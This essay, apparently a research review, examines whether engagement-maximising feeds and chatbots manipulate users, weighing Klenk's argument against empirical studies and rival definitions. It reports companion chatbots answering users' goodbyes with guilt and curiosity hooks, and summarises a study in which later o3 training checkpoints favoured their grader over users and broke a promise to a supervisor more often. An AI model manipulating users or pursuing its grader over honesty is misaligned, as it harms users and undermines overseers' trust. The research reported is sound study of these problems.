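In the same statement, OpenAI acknowledges that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. The company therefore denies aiming for engagement in the narrow sense but confirms that it is interested in engagement in the wide sense.

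Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting suggests this interest is strong. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025 the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and wrote that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

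That target has a number and a deadline, like Mark Zuckerberg's 12 per cent goal for time spent. It doesn't contradict the August statement, because someone who asks one question a day counts as much toward the target as someone who chats for five hours. But it suggests that return visits are a goal, not just a by-product of usefulness.

There is also evidence on the other side. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusions, and some users found it cold. If OpenAI expected to lose users over this, releasing GPT-5 was a sacrifice. We don't know whether OpenAI expected that, and by mid-October it was letting customers choose a friendlier personality.

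Return rates can also influence a model that was not trained on them, because companies consider them when choosing which version to keep. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that this has probably had little effect so far, since a launch test only informs the choice to keep or drop a change, which is far less information than a reward for every reply. But one such choice can still matter if the candidates already differ a lot, as HH did from the version before it.

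### Companion apps when the user says goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test of engagement because the user has clearly said they want to stop. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers classified the 1,200 responses.

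A response counted as manipulative if it used one of six tactics. The most common was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something by leaving, and describing the character physically holding them back.

| App | Carried advertising | Farewells that met a manipulative response |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
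| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The 37 per cent that De Freitas and colleagues give in their summary is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower the average to 31 per cent.

They then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye, and the researchers randomly assigned the bot's reply. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent an average of 0.23 more messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", the averages were 98 seconds and 3.6 messages. All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one.

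Enjoyment didn't explain the difference. The hint of something more to come kept people talking by making them curious, and some of the other replies made people angry enough to answer back. In 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. A system that counts messages would record even these replies as engagement.

The participants were paid and talked to the bot only once, so the experiment can't show how such replies affect app use over months. In another experiment, people who read a reply that induced guilt or described physically restraining them were more inclined to stop using the app than those who read a neutral one. The curiosity hook had no such effect. A company that wanted people to return would therefore have reason to remove the guilt and restraint replies but keep the hook.

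The audit can't establish that the companies trained their chatbots to do this. Language models learn from novels, scripts and online conversations, where characters often beg each other to stay. On Character.ai and PolyBuzz, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and the people who created those characters may have written them as needy or possessive. A company's hidden instructions could also produce the behaviour without any training on user reactions. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open and ask whether designers know how common the behaviour is.

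Chai's result is the strongest reason not to infer that engagement training causes manipulative farewells. Chai has the clearest published record of rewarding continued conversation, yet its app had the lowest share of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes among the five. Its system may have changed since 2023, or the reward may have favoured other ways of keeping people talking. To find out whether training is responsible, researchers would need to send the same goodbyes to the same chatbot before and after engagement training.

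The apps' other features are better evidence of what their makers want, because the makers chose to build them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Linky and Paradot also give it to users for turning on notifications. Such rewards encourage daily use regardless of what the chatbot has learned.

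### What a model is rewarded for and what it pursues

Even if a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, the chatbot may not have learned to pursue that goal. It might have learned to tell good stories, end every reply with a question, or work out what the reward model scores highly and produce it. All of these could earn the same reward during training, but they would lead to different behaviour once the situation changed, for instance if the chatbot came to believe that short conversations now scored better.

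Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test for the last of these possibilities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model follows its grader, the program that scores its work, when it believes that the grader rewards something different from what the user wants.

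They made two copies of each version. One copy read thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy read documents with the preferences reversed. Both then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers calculated

grader gap = (share of code in style f when the grader prefers f) − (share in style f when users prefer f)

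If one copy used the style 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, the gap would be 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only users' preferences would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because a model that had learned only the grader's preferences might predict that users share them.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader over users more than earlier versions did. They also favored the grader over OpenAI's leadership more than earlier versions did. The gaps between users and leadership changed much less, so later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

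The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. According to the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, it broke the promise this often:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
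| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. If the late version had been tested only when it believed its grader valued honesty, it would have looked more honest than the early one.

This is good evidence that training can make a model pursue the grader's approval, as distinct from whatever the grader happens to reward. But it comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the versions tested hadn't gone through the safety training that a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues didn't study chatbots trained on hearts or continued conversations. One of the researchers wrote in a forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the method could be adapted to test for flattery, but they hadn't tried it.

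The distinction between what a company wants and what its model has learned matters less for Klenk's premise at Chai than elsewhere. In Chai's 2023 system, the reward model chose every reply, so the app as a whole selected for continued chatting even though the language model had not learned that goal. When Meta or OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, the company may want people to return while the model has learned only to sound warm. A chatbot trained without any engagement reward could also try to keep its users chatting because it is imitating fiction. It is a separate question whether a chatbot that aims for approval can still give people reasons.

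### Subscriptions and advertising

OpenAI's August 2025 statement also includes the financial argument that people will subscribe "for the long haul" if ChatGPT really helps them. This argument has some merit, because every reply uses computing power and a subscriber who chats all day may cost OpenAI more than they pay.

As an invented example, suppose a chatbot reply costs half a penny to produce. If the company charges £15 a month, it makes £12.50 after costs from a subscriber who receives 500 replies that month and loses £5 on one who receives 4,000. If the service is instead free and earns a penny in advertising for each reply, the company makes £2.50 after costs from the lighter user and £20 from the heavier one.

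The subscription company still has a reason to seek a different kind of engagement. People cancel services they don't use, so it wants them to come back often enough to renew. It may also want heavy users to reach a limit and buy a more expensive plan. De Freitas and colleagues argue that subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases all benefit from longer use. Their argument fits an app that sells extras during a conversation, but it is too simple for fixed-price subscriptions.

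Advertising in a chatbot doesn't always favour long conversations either. An advertiser may value one minute with someone asking which tent to buy more than an hour with someone discussing a break-up. As in Google's advertising auction, the most profitable reply needn't be the most engaging one. The risk that a chatbot will prolong conversations is greater if advertisers pay for each advertisement shown, because every extra message then makes room for another advertisement.

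Among the five apps with manipulative farewells in the farewell audit, the share of such farewells averaged 43 per cent for the three that carried advertising and 29 per cent for the two that didn't. But five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between them, and Chai, which had the lowest share of the five, carried advertising.

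## Ranking by surveys and quality ratings instead of clicks

If a company gives up engagement for something else and never expects to get it back, its system isn't aiming for maximum engagement. Evidence of such sacrifices would come from the parts of ranking systems that don't predict what the user will do, such as penalties for fake accounts and low-quality news. Thorburn and colleagues base their statement that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement" on these parts.

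The workshop behind *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* pooled experience from seven platforms and produced a longer list:

| Signal | Example | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, the same for every viewer | LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" | The company decides what counts as quality |
| Survey about a single item | "Is this post worth your time?" | Few people see the survey, so a model has to guess everyone else's answers |
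| User control | A "see less like this" button | On most platforms, a few per cent of users at most touch the controls |
| Approval from different groups | X's Community Notes favours notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful | It still depends on what users do |

Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about single items. One reported that its predictions of people's answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation. Participants said that people rarely give a rating below four out of five. This may be why YouTube once offered viewers one negative option, "not good", and four positive ones, ending with "absolutely outstanding".

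The effect of a user control depends heavily on its default setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72 per cent of people chose to hide like counts on posts, but 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default. A company can therefore add a control, leave it off by default, and lose very little engagement.

Feedback from the few people who use controls can help platforms rank posts for everyone else. In 2022 Facebook used clicks on the X in the corner of a post to predict which posts other people would dislike. When it added this prediction to the ranking, people were 3.3 per cent more likely to call posts worth their time, and viral inflammatory posts became 8 to 10 per cent less common.

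### Losing clicks now to keep users later

Many workshop participants had found that higher-quality posts tend to have lower predicted engagement. Most platforms still give quality ratings substantial weight, so they must be sacrificing some engagement, at least in the short run. But participants also believed that using many kinds of quality rating brings more users back in the long run. The public tests they cite fit this belief. In YouTube's test of demoting tabloid-style videos and Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms, an early loss of use later turned into a gain.

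Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their predictions of survey responses correlated with long-term retention, but participants knew of no clear public evidence of this.

Facebook's year-long notifications test ended with higher satisfaction and more use. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that is trained on survey answers and helps choose which short videos to show. The survey asks viewers how closely a video fits their interests, with five possible answers, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Social Media Today reported that Meta said the match between its recommendations and people's true interests had risen from 48.3 per cent to more than 70 per cent, and that the result "encourages repeat visits". Engagement and retention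 rose along with satisfaction, so Meta didn't have to choose between engagement and satisfaction.

Pinterest, a site for collecting images and ideas, makes a similar case in *A better internet is possible*. It ranks posts partly by how often people save them, and says this favours how-to videos and self-care ideas over conspiracy theories. Saving a post is still a form of engagement, though it probably reveals more about what someone wants than viewing it does.

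All of this is compatible with maximising engagement over a longer period. Suppose people spend an average of 60 minutes a day on a service and 5 per cent of the remaining users leave each month. The company removes clickbait, which cuts the average to 57 minutes but also cuts monthly departures to 4 per cent. Total use is at first 5 per cent lower than it would have been with the clickbait, but it is level after five months and 8 per cent higher after a year. A company that cared only about total minutes would therefore also remove the clickbait if it looked a year ahead.

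A change that permanently lowers retention would be the decisive test of a company's aim. A company that wants people to use its service for as many years as possible would reverse the change once it knew the effect, whereas one that valued quality for its own sake might keep it. Outsiders would need a test long enough to show that the lost users didn't return, and evidence that the company saw the result and kept the change anyway.

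The workshop paper contains no example. The closest is Cunningham's statement that platforms limit nudity and hate speech even where this reduces their daily users, but without a particular test or numbers to support it. The motive would also matter, because a company that accepted a permanent loss of users to please advertisers would no longer be maximising engagement, but wouldn't necessarily be paying more attention to users' reasons.

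The other known cases in which companies accepted less use also don't settle whether any company has knowingly given up users for their own good. Facebook accepted less use in 2017 but thought the business would benefit in the long run. TikTok's screen-time prompt slightly reduced teenagers' use, but nobody has published its effect on return visits. Companies seldom publish their tests, so the lack of a clear example isn't strong evidence that none exists. But a company that had knowingly given up users for their own good would have had strong reason to tell Congress or a jury.

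### A user with two selves

A company can also make people worse off while sincerely trying to please them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how, and introduces it with the example of the party guest and the bowl of crisps. In the model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to the current item and a reflective self that thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

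Four numbers describe a session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item grips the impulsive self, so that the person carries on without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

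The session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average and brings a net benefit of v − W per item. In the second, it has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These items bring no benefit and cost W each. Adding the phases together gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

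The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose W is 1 and a company tries four changes to its feed:

| Feed | v | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| More moreish | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish and more valuable | 1.8 | 4/5 | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
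| Very moreish | 1.5 | 4/5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The second, third and fourth feeds all lengthen the session from five items to six. Two make the user better off and one makes the user worse off, but a company that observes only session length can't tell them apart. The fourth feed also shows that moreishness isn't always bad, since a gripping video can be worth watching.

The person would lose 0.5 by visiting the fifth feed, and so stays away. If the company raised only p, sessions would grow to 7.5 items at p = 0.71 and then drop to zero. At that peak, the person's net benefit is exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

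Under this model, retention also seems to be a poor safeguard. The person keeps coming back as long as the net benefit is above zero, so someone who gets 0.1 from each visit is as loyal as someone who gets 3. Real users differ, so a company would see them leave gradually instead of all at once. But many people open apps out of habit, without the reflective self deciding to, and their return visits are even weaker evidence of whether they benefit.

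Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, so the harm in their model comes from misreading what users' behaviour shows. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) says most research on recommenders makes the same mistake by treating past behaviour as the truth about what people prefer. If companies share this belief, some may maximise engagement because they think it gives users what they want. Klenk's premise would then be true of their software, but that wouldn't be evidence of ill will.

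### Field experiments with other feeds

William Brady of Northwestern University and ten colleagues tested three feeds on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and one limited the influence of extreme users who post a lot. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, they recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each person one feed for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

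The engagement-based feed contained more toxic political posts than the chronological feed. It also contained about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People with this feed overestimated how much others in their network disliked the opposing party. The feed that limited extreme users contained less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, and after the election, people with it said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

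The university's two descriptions of the third feed differ. In one, the feed made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. In the other, Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), it only gave less weight to overrepresented accounts and did not judge content. The drop in toxicity is more interesting if the second description is right, because the first kind of feed would reduce toxicity by design.

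The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which is surprising for a feed built to produce engagement. It may have been less effective than a commercial feed, which has far more data to learn from. Posts, likes and shares also don't measure how long people scroll. Brady said people hadn't left the alternative feed out of boredom, but Bluesky's users lean left and eight weeks is too short to measure retention over years.

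*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger and longer test on commercial platforms. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months. The 9,386 participants either kept their normal feeds or got one of five alternatives. One alternative added reliable news, and another moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down. On average, the alternatives slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. They also cut daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but raised it by 19 seconds on X.

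Outsiders without access to its data were able to increase the time people spent on X on desktop computers, so X's ranking wasn't achieving the maximum there. X might have been trying to maximise time and doing it badly, or it might have been pursuing replies instead, as its published weights suggest. Participants who saw the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the version that added news and one that showed politicians and groups taking unexpected positions.

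### Hiding toxic posts

Removing toxic posts without replacing them reduces engagement more clearly. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) gave 742 people a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a random group, it also hid posts and comments that a program judged rude or disrespectful, about 7 per cent of the total. Over six weeks, this group spent 9.2 per cent less time on Facebook than the rest, and saw 27 per cent fewer advertisements there and 6 per cent fewer on Twitter. They also spent 22 per cent more time on related websites, such as Reddit, so a company that hid toxic posts when its rivals did not could lose users to them.

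If a platform hid such posts permanently and accepted these losses, that could well be the kind of sacrifice missing from the public record. But six weeks is too short to show whether the lost use would return.

The researchers then tested whether people engage with toxic posts because they like them. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18 per cent more likely to open the comments. But participants seemed to want more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read similar neutral posts, which suggests they disliked it. There was no such difference for a post that only contained swearing. The hateful post resembles the moreish feed in the two-selves model, because it attracts clicks from people who would rather not have seen it.

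*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, reports a second experiment, in which an extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit from some of 664 people for six weeks. Their symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a control group, and they also became lonelier. Hiding a similar share of posts at random for part of the control group had no such effect. The researchers suggest that even hostile posts can give people a sense of what their friends and political allies care about. If they are right, hiding toxic posts can reduce both engagement and well-being, so a company's refusal to hide them doesn't prove that it puts engagement first.

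### Stated interests and clicks in a news app

A ranking system that follows stated preferences depends on how those preferences are measured. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gave people one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded what they interacted with. They then divided ten coins among the posts according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave it one coin or none. Since the average was 1.25 coins per post, giving a post one coin hardly meant rejecting it.

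Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared the interests people listed with what they clicked over six months in a real news app. For 77 per cent of the 698 users in this comparison, the category they clicked most was among their listed interests. Much of this overlap arises because many people list and click the same popular categories. When Park shuffled the lists between users, the figure was still 62 per cent.

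Park also compared each user's listed interests with their three most-clicked categories, dividing the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. If someone lists politics, science and culture but mostly clicks politics, sport and crime, one of the five categories is on both lists, so the score is 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. Stated interests predict clicks somewhat better than chance but leave out much of what people read.

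This gap may be due more to the app's headline sections, or to readers' own habits, than to its recommendations. About two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. Where Park could compare a click with the user's recommendations for that day, the clicked article was among them only 11 per cent of the time, compared with the 9 per cent expected by chance.

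## Whether aiming at engagement rules out giving people reasons

Showing that a feed or chatbot aims for maximum engagement doesn't show that it manipulates people. Klenk must also show that a system with this aim disregards people's reasons.

### Klenk's argument

Klenk defines manipulation by what the influencer aims at and what the influencer ignores. An agent M manipulates a person S when

a) M aims to get S to behave in some way, by some method, and

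b) M disregards whether that method reveals to S whatever reasons S may have for behaving that way.

Condition (b) concerns the method, so it can be met even when S has good reasons. A school board that rearranges the canteen so that pupils pick healthier food meets both conditions. The pupils have good reasons to eat well, but the new layout doesn't show them any. Klenk also counts a mother who promises her son chocolate tomorrow if he goes to bed now. That verdict is doubtful, since she gives the boy a reason to go to bed and tells him what it is.

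With the steps written out, the argument is:

1. An agent that aims at a behaviour and disregards whether its method reveals the person's reasons for it manipulates that person.
2. Some intelligent software agents aim to maximise engagement.
3. The aim of maximising engagement "crowds out" the aim of revealing reasons.
4. So these agents disregard whether their methods reveal reasons.
5. So some intelligent software agents manipulate their users.

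Under the 2020 definition, M manipulates "only if" the two conditions hold, which is too weak for step 1. Klenk's fuller statement of the view, *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), corrects this to "if and only if" and extends the definition to what people think and feel.

Klenk is inconsistent about how strong step 3 is. The introduction to the 2020 paper says that maximising a behaviour "necessarily" crowds out the intention to reveal reasons for it, so we could know this without studying any particular system. The later discussion says only that such agents are "unlikely" to intend to reveal reasons.

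### Maximising engagement within limits

Klenk supports the stronger version of step 3 by pointing out that nobody can intend two things that exclude each other, such as leaving a room and staying in it. But engaging people and showing them reasons don't exclude each other, because a single message can do both.

Suppose a language-learning company wants people to practise tonight. It can send "We miss you!", which gets 12 per cent of them to open the app, or "Practise now and you'll remember more of yesterday's words", which gets 9 per cent. The company will send the first message if it only wants to maximise opens, but if it also requires every message to give a true reason, it will send the second and lose three percentage points.

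The second app is designed for engagement and also to give people reasons. Klenk could answer that it doesn't aim for *maximum* engagement, because it gives up some engagement to do this. That is fair, but then step 3 holds only for the strongest version of the claim about engagement, which allows no such loss. A system whose main aim is engagement may also aim to give people reasons.

A limit on the pursuit of engagement matters to this question only if it concerns the reasons people are given. Platforms that restrict nudity to please advertisers give up engagement, but this doesn't give users a reason to watch anything. Facebook's demotion of clickbait comes closer, because a misleading headline hides information readers need to decide whether to open the article.

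Ranking by surveys doesn't solve the problem either. A feed that showed only videos people later call worth their time might fit their reasons for watching, but it would be in the same position as the school canteen if the company chose the order without caring whether it revealed those reasons. Disregard for reasons, as Klenk defines it, doesn't depend on engagement, so a company could stop pursuing engagement and still manipulate people.

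### Giving reasons because it works

Christopher Burr, who co-wrote the 2018 review, put a related objection to Klenk. A system that aims to bring people back may do best by giving them reasons, because that builds trust. Klenk grants this but replies that the system is still manipulative, because it gives reasons only as a means and would do something else if that worked better.

Klenk gives the example of Cronometer, a nutrition app that emails customers to say that most people who log at least one activity in their first week keep using the app. The email gives customers a reason to log something, and the company may well have intended it to. But if the company chose the email only because such emails work, Klenk would say it intended to pick whatever makes the desired action most likely.

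The email's reason is also weaker than it looks. Keen customers are more likely both to log an activity and to keep using the app, so logging may not cause them to stay. Even if it does, that is a reason to log an activity only for people who want to keep using the app.

The language app shows why such cases are hard to judge from outside. If the message about remembering words got 13 per cent of people to open the app, both versions of the app would send it. They would act differently only if "We miss you!" became more effective again.

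To apply Klenk's test in *(Online) Manipulation* to the reminders sent by the meditation app Headspace, we therefore ask whether its designers would have chosen them even if the reminders hadn't revealed any reasons to be mindful. By Klenk's definition, a "yes" means the reminders are manipulative, although the paper's manuscript has the answers reversed.

This hypothetical test is better than asking whether the company values revealing reasons for its own sake, as Klenk sometimes does. A shopkeeper might have profit as a final aim but refuse to sell anything by a method that hides its faults, so reasons still limit how they pursue profit. This shopkeeper passes the test, while one who is honest only as long as honesty is profitable fails it.

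Many real sellers are probably of the second kind, and Klenk accepts that the view makes "very many economic interactions" manipulative. Klenk's defence is that manipulation is somewhat worse than persuasion, other things being equal, but often permissible, for instance with small children.

The defence is consistent, but it makes the conclusion about feeds much less alarming. If a feed manipulates people only in the sense that a supermarket does when it puts sweets by the till, critics need another fact to show the feed is worse. A feed sorted by time may also count as manipulative if a company offers it to attract visits and doesn't care whether the order reveals reasons. In that case, Klenk's account can't explain why people object more to ranking by engagement.

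The further fact might be that people lose autonomy, the ability to run their own lives. Klenk argued in 2020 that manipulation tends to reduce autonomy because it gives people fewer chances to assess their reasons. But Klenk and Hancock had pointed out in *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) that someone can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous. Researchers therefore have to test whether a given technology reduces autonomy.

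### Whose aim it is

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe the common view that only something with intentions can manipulate. The philosopher Marcia Baron supports it by noting that it would be strange to apologise for manipulating someone without meaning to. On this view, software without intentions, such as a ranking formula, is at most a tool that people use to manipulate each other.

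Klenk's first answer was that software has states similar enough to intentions, such as the goal its reward defines. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk relies on functions instead. Some websites make it easy to subscribe and very hard to cancel. This design's function is to keep people paying, which explains why it exists, even if no employee set out to trap anyone. A recommender can likewise have the function of keeping people watching. It manipulates them if the aim of revealing reasons to them plays no part in explaining what it shows.

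In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk summarise a chapter by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, who think that manipulation by engagement-maximising systems emerges from many people's actions and can't be traced to anyone's intentions. In another chapter, Jessica Pepp and colleagues suggest that we might talk as if machines manipulate us even if they don't literally do so.

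The evidence best supports the claim about functions. Chai's 2023 companion app sent whichever draft reply had the highest predicted chance of keeping the user chatting. That choice didn't depend on whether the reply gave the user a reason to stay, so the app meets Klenk's condition (b) whatever its developers felt about their users. X's published weights also support the claim, since none of the main ones measures whether a post helps someone decide if it is worth reading.

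Evidence about designers' intentions is less complete. Mark Zuckerberg's 12 per cent goal and YouTube's billion-hour target show that executives wanted more use, but not whether anyone at either company would have rejected a method because it hid people's reasons from them. The evidence is weakest for the claim that the software has aims of its own. When a company trains a chatbot with reinforcement learning, knowing the reward isn't enough to tell what the chatbot has learned to pursue.

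### Whether software can grasp reasons

Klenk's second argument would make all this evidence unnecessary. Software, Klenk writes, understands people only through correlations. It may find that users aged 25 to 30 often like travel and new experiences, and predict that a trip will excite them. But a person's reasons aren't the same as what they currently want. Some philosophers think that reasons don't depend on our desires, while others think they depend on what we would want after careful thought. On either view, clicks alone don't show what a person's reasons are. If software can't grasp reasons, it can't aim to reveal them, so all its attempts to influence people are manipulative.

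In the 2022 paper, Klenk adds that most AI can't understand causes, let alone the more complicated relation between a reason and what it is a reason for.

Today's chatbots can discuss reasons with people, while a recommender trained on clicks could plausibly be described as only observing their behaviour. If you ask a chatbot whether to take a job in another city, it can list the higher rent and the distance from your elderly parents, ask which matters more to you, and revise its advice when you answer. It can do this because it learned from text in which people state their reasons and argue about them.

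Klenk's own example of giving a reason is telling a smoker what experts say about cancer, which doesn't require the speaker to understand how smoking damages cells. This weakens an objection Klenk could make, that a chatbot only reproduces patterns in text without grasping what a reason is. Klenk also counts software as having aims if its behaviour merely resembles having them. It would be inconsistent to accept a resemblance when calling software manipulative but require real understanding before saying that it gives reasons.

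The second argument therefore fails as a claim about all software, but it doesn't follow that chatbots aim to give people reasons. A chatbot may be able to state reasons without choosing its words in order to reveal them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong. This may be because the people who rate replies during training are taken in by a confident tone. A chatbot might likewise learn to give reasons because raters like them.

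Klenk borrows a similar case from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician uses rational arguments only because they win votes. To find out whether a chatbot resembles this politician, researchers could adapt the test that Apollo Research and OpenAI ran on o3. They could lead one copy of a model to believe its grader rewards persuasive answers, and another copy to believe its grader rewards accurate ones. If the first copy used misleading arguments much more often than the second, the model would probably be giving reasons only when it expected them to be rewarded.

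### Accounts that require hidden influence

The best-known rival view is that manipulation is "hidden influence", a phrase from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2018). In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they describe online manipulation as covert influence on people's decisions that targets and exploits their weaknesses. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision.

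This view makes it easy to separate manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which are both done openly. Klenk objects that manipulation can be open too. In an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels out of guilt, though she may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also describes a moderate Republican who understands that radicals on Twitter are trying to make her angry, but still ends up resenting the Left more.

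Defenders of the hidden-influence view could reply that she understands the general method without noticing how each post affects her. That reply is reasonable for the Twitter case but less convincing for the father, whose method is obvious every time he uses it.

Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's vanity has not manipulated the buyer if the buyer sees through it. Klenk finds it odd that the buyer's alertness should determine what the salesman was doing. The view might also encourage governments to educate the public rather than regulate companies. Susser and colleagues can partly avoid the objection, since they can still condemn the salesman's failed appeal as attempted manipulation.

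*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) lists three things that might have to be hidden for influence to count as manipulation: the intended result, the psychological mechanism and the way the influence was produced. If hiding the last is enough, any influential text written by a chatbot is manipulative unless it is labelled as written by a chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition. They describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might use:

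- *Incentive*: influencing people in a certain way increases the system's reward during training.
- *Intent*: the system's behaviour looks like the result of reasoning or planning about how to achieve something, and not like an accident.
- *Covertness*: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

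A system can have an incentive without acting on it, for example because it had too little training to learn the tactic that would be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues illustrate such an incentive with a recommender that leads people into a long series of videos, which they finish only because they have already spent so much time watching.

They think covertness is probably necessary, because an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. Barnhill's example is a problem for this division too. The daughter doesn't welcome her father's pressure, but he hasn't forced her to stay at home.

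The accounts need different evidence:

| Account | What researchers would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Klenk | Why the system or its designers chose a method, and whether they would have chosen it if it revealed no reasons |
| Susser and colleagues | What users know about the influence and how easily they could discover it |
| Carroll and colleagues: incentive | What the system's whole training setup rewards, including the data it imitates |
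| Intent | Whether the system changes its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change |
| Covertness | How well users understand what the system is doing |
| Harm | How users would have changed without the system |

Whether Chai's method is manipulative depends on the definition. On Klenk's account, the published procedure is enough to call it manipulative. On the hidden-influence view, the answer depends on what users know, so a reply that would manipulate one person might not manipulate another who had read Chai's paper. The incentive Carroll and colleagues describe is clearly present, because the app selects replies that keep people talking. But the figures in Chai's paper on conversation length and return visits can't show whether users are harmed.

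Carroll and colleagues warn that users' own accounts may be unreliable, because people may misunderstand how a system works and because asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. Harm is also hard to measure, since researchers must decide what "without the system" means. Comparisons with a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no feed at all might each give a different answer.

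### Explanations and user controls

Platforms give people some explanation of why they see what they see. European law requires general descriptions, and some platforms also explain individual items, for example with a note that you commented on similar videos.

An explanation of why the system picked a video isn't the same as a reason to watch it, but it can still help. If you learn that the system picked a video because you watched three others about the same celebrity, you may decide you have seen enough.

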